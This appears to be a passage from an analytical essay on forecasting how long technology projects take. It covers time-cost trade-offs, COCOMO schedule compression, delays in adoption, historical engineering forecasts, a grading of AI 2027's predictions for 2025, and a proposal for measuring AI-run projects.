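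The real gain would often be smaller, because a team that tries one approach at a time can learn from its failures. Scherer also found that speed costs more when a team wants to be nearly certain of success. Doing all the work in one period cost about 4.3 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods for a 99% chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much for a 50% chance.

Going faster can even save money. Scherer's later paper describes economist Richard Nelson's example of an air force building prototypes of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million, and then has a 40% chance of turning out to be a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise, it is a poor design, which needs another 50 months and $100 million.

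With one prototype, the average project takes 58 months and costs $90 million. With two built at the same time, it takes 50.8 months and costs $88 million, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. Five would cut the time to about 42 months but raise the cost to about $104 million. Adding more prototypes could not bring the average time below 40 months, because even a good design takes 20 months to prototype and 20 more to finish.

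General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, went further and insisted to Scherer that the fastest way was always the cheapest. Scherer thought he had overheads in mind, since a slow project has to keep paying for its offices and staff. Overheads do add to the cost of needlessly slow projects, but that doesn't mean every project would save money by going faster.

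Evidence from real companies is thinner. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the trade-off between development time and cost for 29 new products. They also examined how much companies overlapped development stages, and compared actual development times with those that would have earned the most profit. That last comparison is valid only if the managers' estimates were correct, so it partly reflects what the managers believed.

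Software engineers have a stricter rule. An article in Communications of the ACM (2019) claims that extra staff can't shorten a software project by more than 25% from its most efficient schedule, and that this "seems a universal constant". Under this rule, a project whose most efficient schedule is 12 months would take at least nine. The rule goes back to Barry Boehm, whose cost model, COCOMO, is one of the best known in the field. In COCOMO's second version, cutting the schedule by 15% raises the cost by 14%, and cutting it by 25% raises the cost by 43%.

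The limit may come more from the model than from software development itself. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model* notes in its abstract that the model doesn't allow schedule cuts of more than 25%. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, by Yang, Chen, Boehm and colleagues, compared the model's schedules with those of 161 real projects. Managers had reported a normal schedule for 99 of them.

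| Actual time as a share of the model's estimate | Projects reported as normal |
|---|---|
| Under 77% | 19 |
| 77% to 95% | 24 |
| 95% to 110% | 14 |
| 110% to 152% | 33 |
| Over 152% | 9 |

Either some of the 19 fastest projects came close to the limit or beat it without anyone noticing, or the model's estimates were wrong. The second explanation is probably more important, because many projects also ran far over their estimates. In either case, the data don't show a hard limit at 75%.

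Even if the rule holds for people, it may not hold for AI. It concerns adding people who think at normal speed and must learn the project from busy colleagues. AI workers can be faster as well as more numerous, and new copies don't need that training. Projects would still have to wait for some steps, such as customers trying a version and reporting problems. The studies of programmers who use AI suggest that such steps already limit how much releases speed up when programmers code faster.

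### From invention to wide use

Working inventions usually take much longer to come into wide use than people expect. Edwin Mansfield (1961) studied 12 innovations in the American coal, steel, brewing and railway industries. It took 7.8 years on average for half of the large firms to adopt an innovation, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, although newer technologies spread faster.

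Such lags begin where most bottom-up estimates end, so they matter only if the estimate runs until the technology is widely used. AI might not affect some of these delays, such as waiting for old machines to wear out, but it might affect others, such as training staff.

### The record of exploratory engineering

Epoch AI's essay defends exploratory engineering with two successes. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 argument about space travel used an equation he derived for the motion of a rocket. He calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would produce exhaust fast enough for a rocket to escape the Earth's gravity, whereas gunpowder would not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals to nearly the whole world. Engineers put the first satellite in such a position about 19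 years later.

Denain and Ho admit they selected these examples to make their point, and that a list of all the failed attempts might look much worse. They also say their task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because showing that a technology has a plausible route is different from predicting when it will exist. This argument is a defence of exploratory engineering, but not of bottom-up estimates of development time.

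In a letter published in early 1945, Arthur C. Clarke guessed that relay satellites were "perhaps half a century ahead". He had the physics right, but his estimate was about 2.6 times the actual wait. He also expected people to live on the satellites, partly because the electronics of the time needed constant repair. Transistors later made a crew unnecessary, which removed one of the hardest parts of the project.

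Tsiolkovsky's figure of 41 years depends on which achievement counts as the endpoint. It ends with the rocket that reached space in 1944, which burned alcohol rather than the hydrogen he had recommended. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after his paper, and hydrogen-burning rockets flew only in the 1960s. He could not have used his equation to predict which of these would come first or how long any would take, because it has no terms for engineers, money or war.

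Systematic studies avoid counting only the successful forecasts by grading every forecast on a list written beforehand. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel grade them. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true in time, but fewer than half had in every other field. Computing improved steadily for decades, which made extrapolation easy, so forecasters who predict progress in chips well may not do as well with nanofactories.

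Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on the next five years of AI had the same strengths and weaknesses as Clarke's proposal. *Introducing AI 2027* praises it for getting almost everything right but lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so he expected the waits to be two to three times as long as they were. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

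### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, also made dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared them with what happened in 2025 and scored each one by pace, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
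|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score started at 72%, so it rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. OpenAI has since stopped relying on this test, after an audit in February 2026 found that many of its harder problems reject correct answers. Slow progress on it is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

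The 65% figure depends on grading choices. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because seven of the 15 are about computing power. For time horizons, the same data give a pace 1.04 times that of a typical run of the group's original model, but 0.66 times that of its published line, which contained an error.

The prediction about how much AI speeds up research did badly because the group had assumed too high a value for early 2025. It had not yet seen a randomised trial in which METR found that programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate was about the value it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. One member wrote in reply to a commenter that they "really wish" they had better estimates of this effect. The lack of good estimates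 is a serious problem for anyone using the division method.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the one-year takeoff would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the 65% figure comes from grading AI progress before the takeoff, while people still did most of the research. It can't show whether the next step would take people 19 years, or whether AI would do it 25 times faster.

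It is even less of a test for other technologies. The scenario puts the rapid growth of robots and factories in 2028, as Lifland explained to AXRP, so nobody can grade that part yet. A wrong date for the AI's arrival also wouldn't affect a bottom-up estimate, because the estimate starts from that date.

Forecasters as a group also erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, they expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much in response to overshooting.

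Scoring the inputs separately is more useful than giving the whole forecast a single grade. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of when powerful AI would arrive. According to the retrospective, her figures for spending and the price of computing power were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. That one error was enough to ruin the forecast, because over five years it is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement.

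### The most useful data from AI-run projects

The best test would use real projects in which AI workers do most of the thinking and someone publishes the time estimate before work begins. The projects should include physical work, such as developing a catalyst or a battery material, because software projects test few of the assumptions about laboratories. They should also be short, because estimators would learn more from forty two-month projects than from one seven-year project.

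For each task, the team would record when it could have started, when it did start and when it ended. It would also record how long the AI worked, how long it waited and for what, and when a person had to help. Total hours or tokens wouldn't be enough, since they don't show which tasks were on the critical path. The records must include abandoned projects.

Ideally, the organisers would randomly assign similar projects to AI workers and to human teams with the same equipment, which would measure the progress multiplier directly. Without random assignment, a company could make AI look faster than it is by giving it the easiest projects. Varying the number and speed of the AI workers would also test whether adding workers helps as little as the task graph implies, and whether speeding them up helps as much.

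Such records would show why an estimate failed. Suppose an estimator predicts ten weeks, made up of four two-week rounds of experiments and two weeks for deliveries, but the project takes 16. With the actual number of rounds, six, the model predicts 14 weeks. The other two weeks went to a safety review that nobody had listed. The estimator then knows that the speed factors were fine, and that the next estimate needs a better guess at the number of rounds and an allowance for missing tasks.
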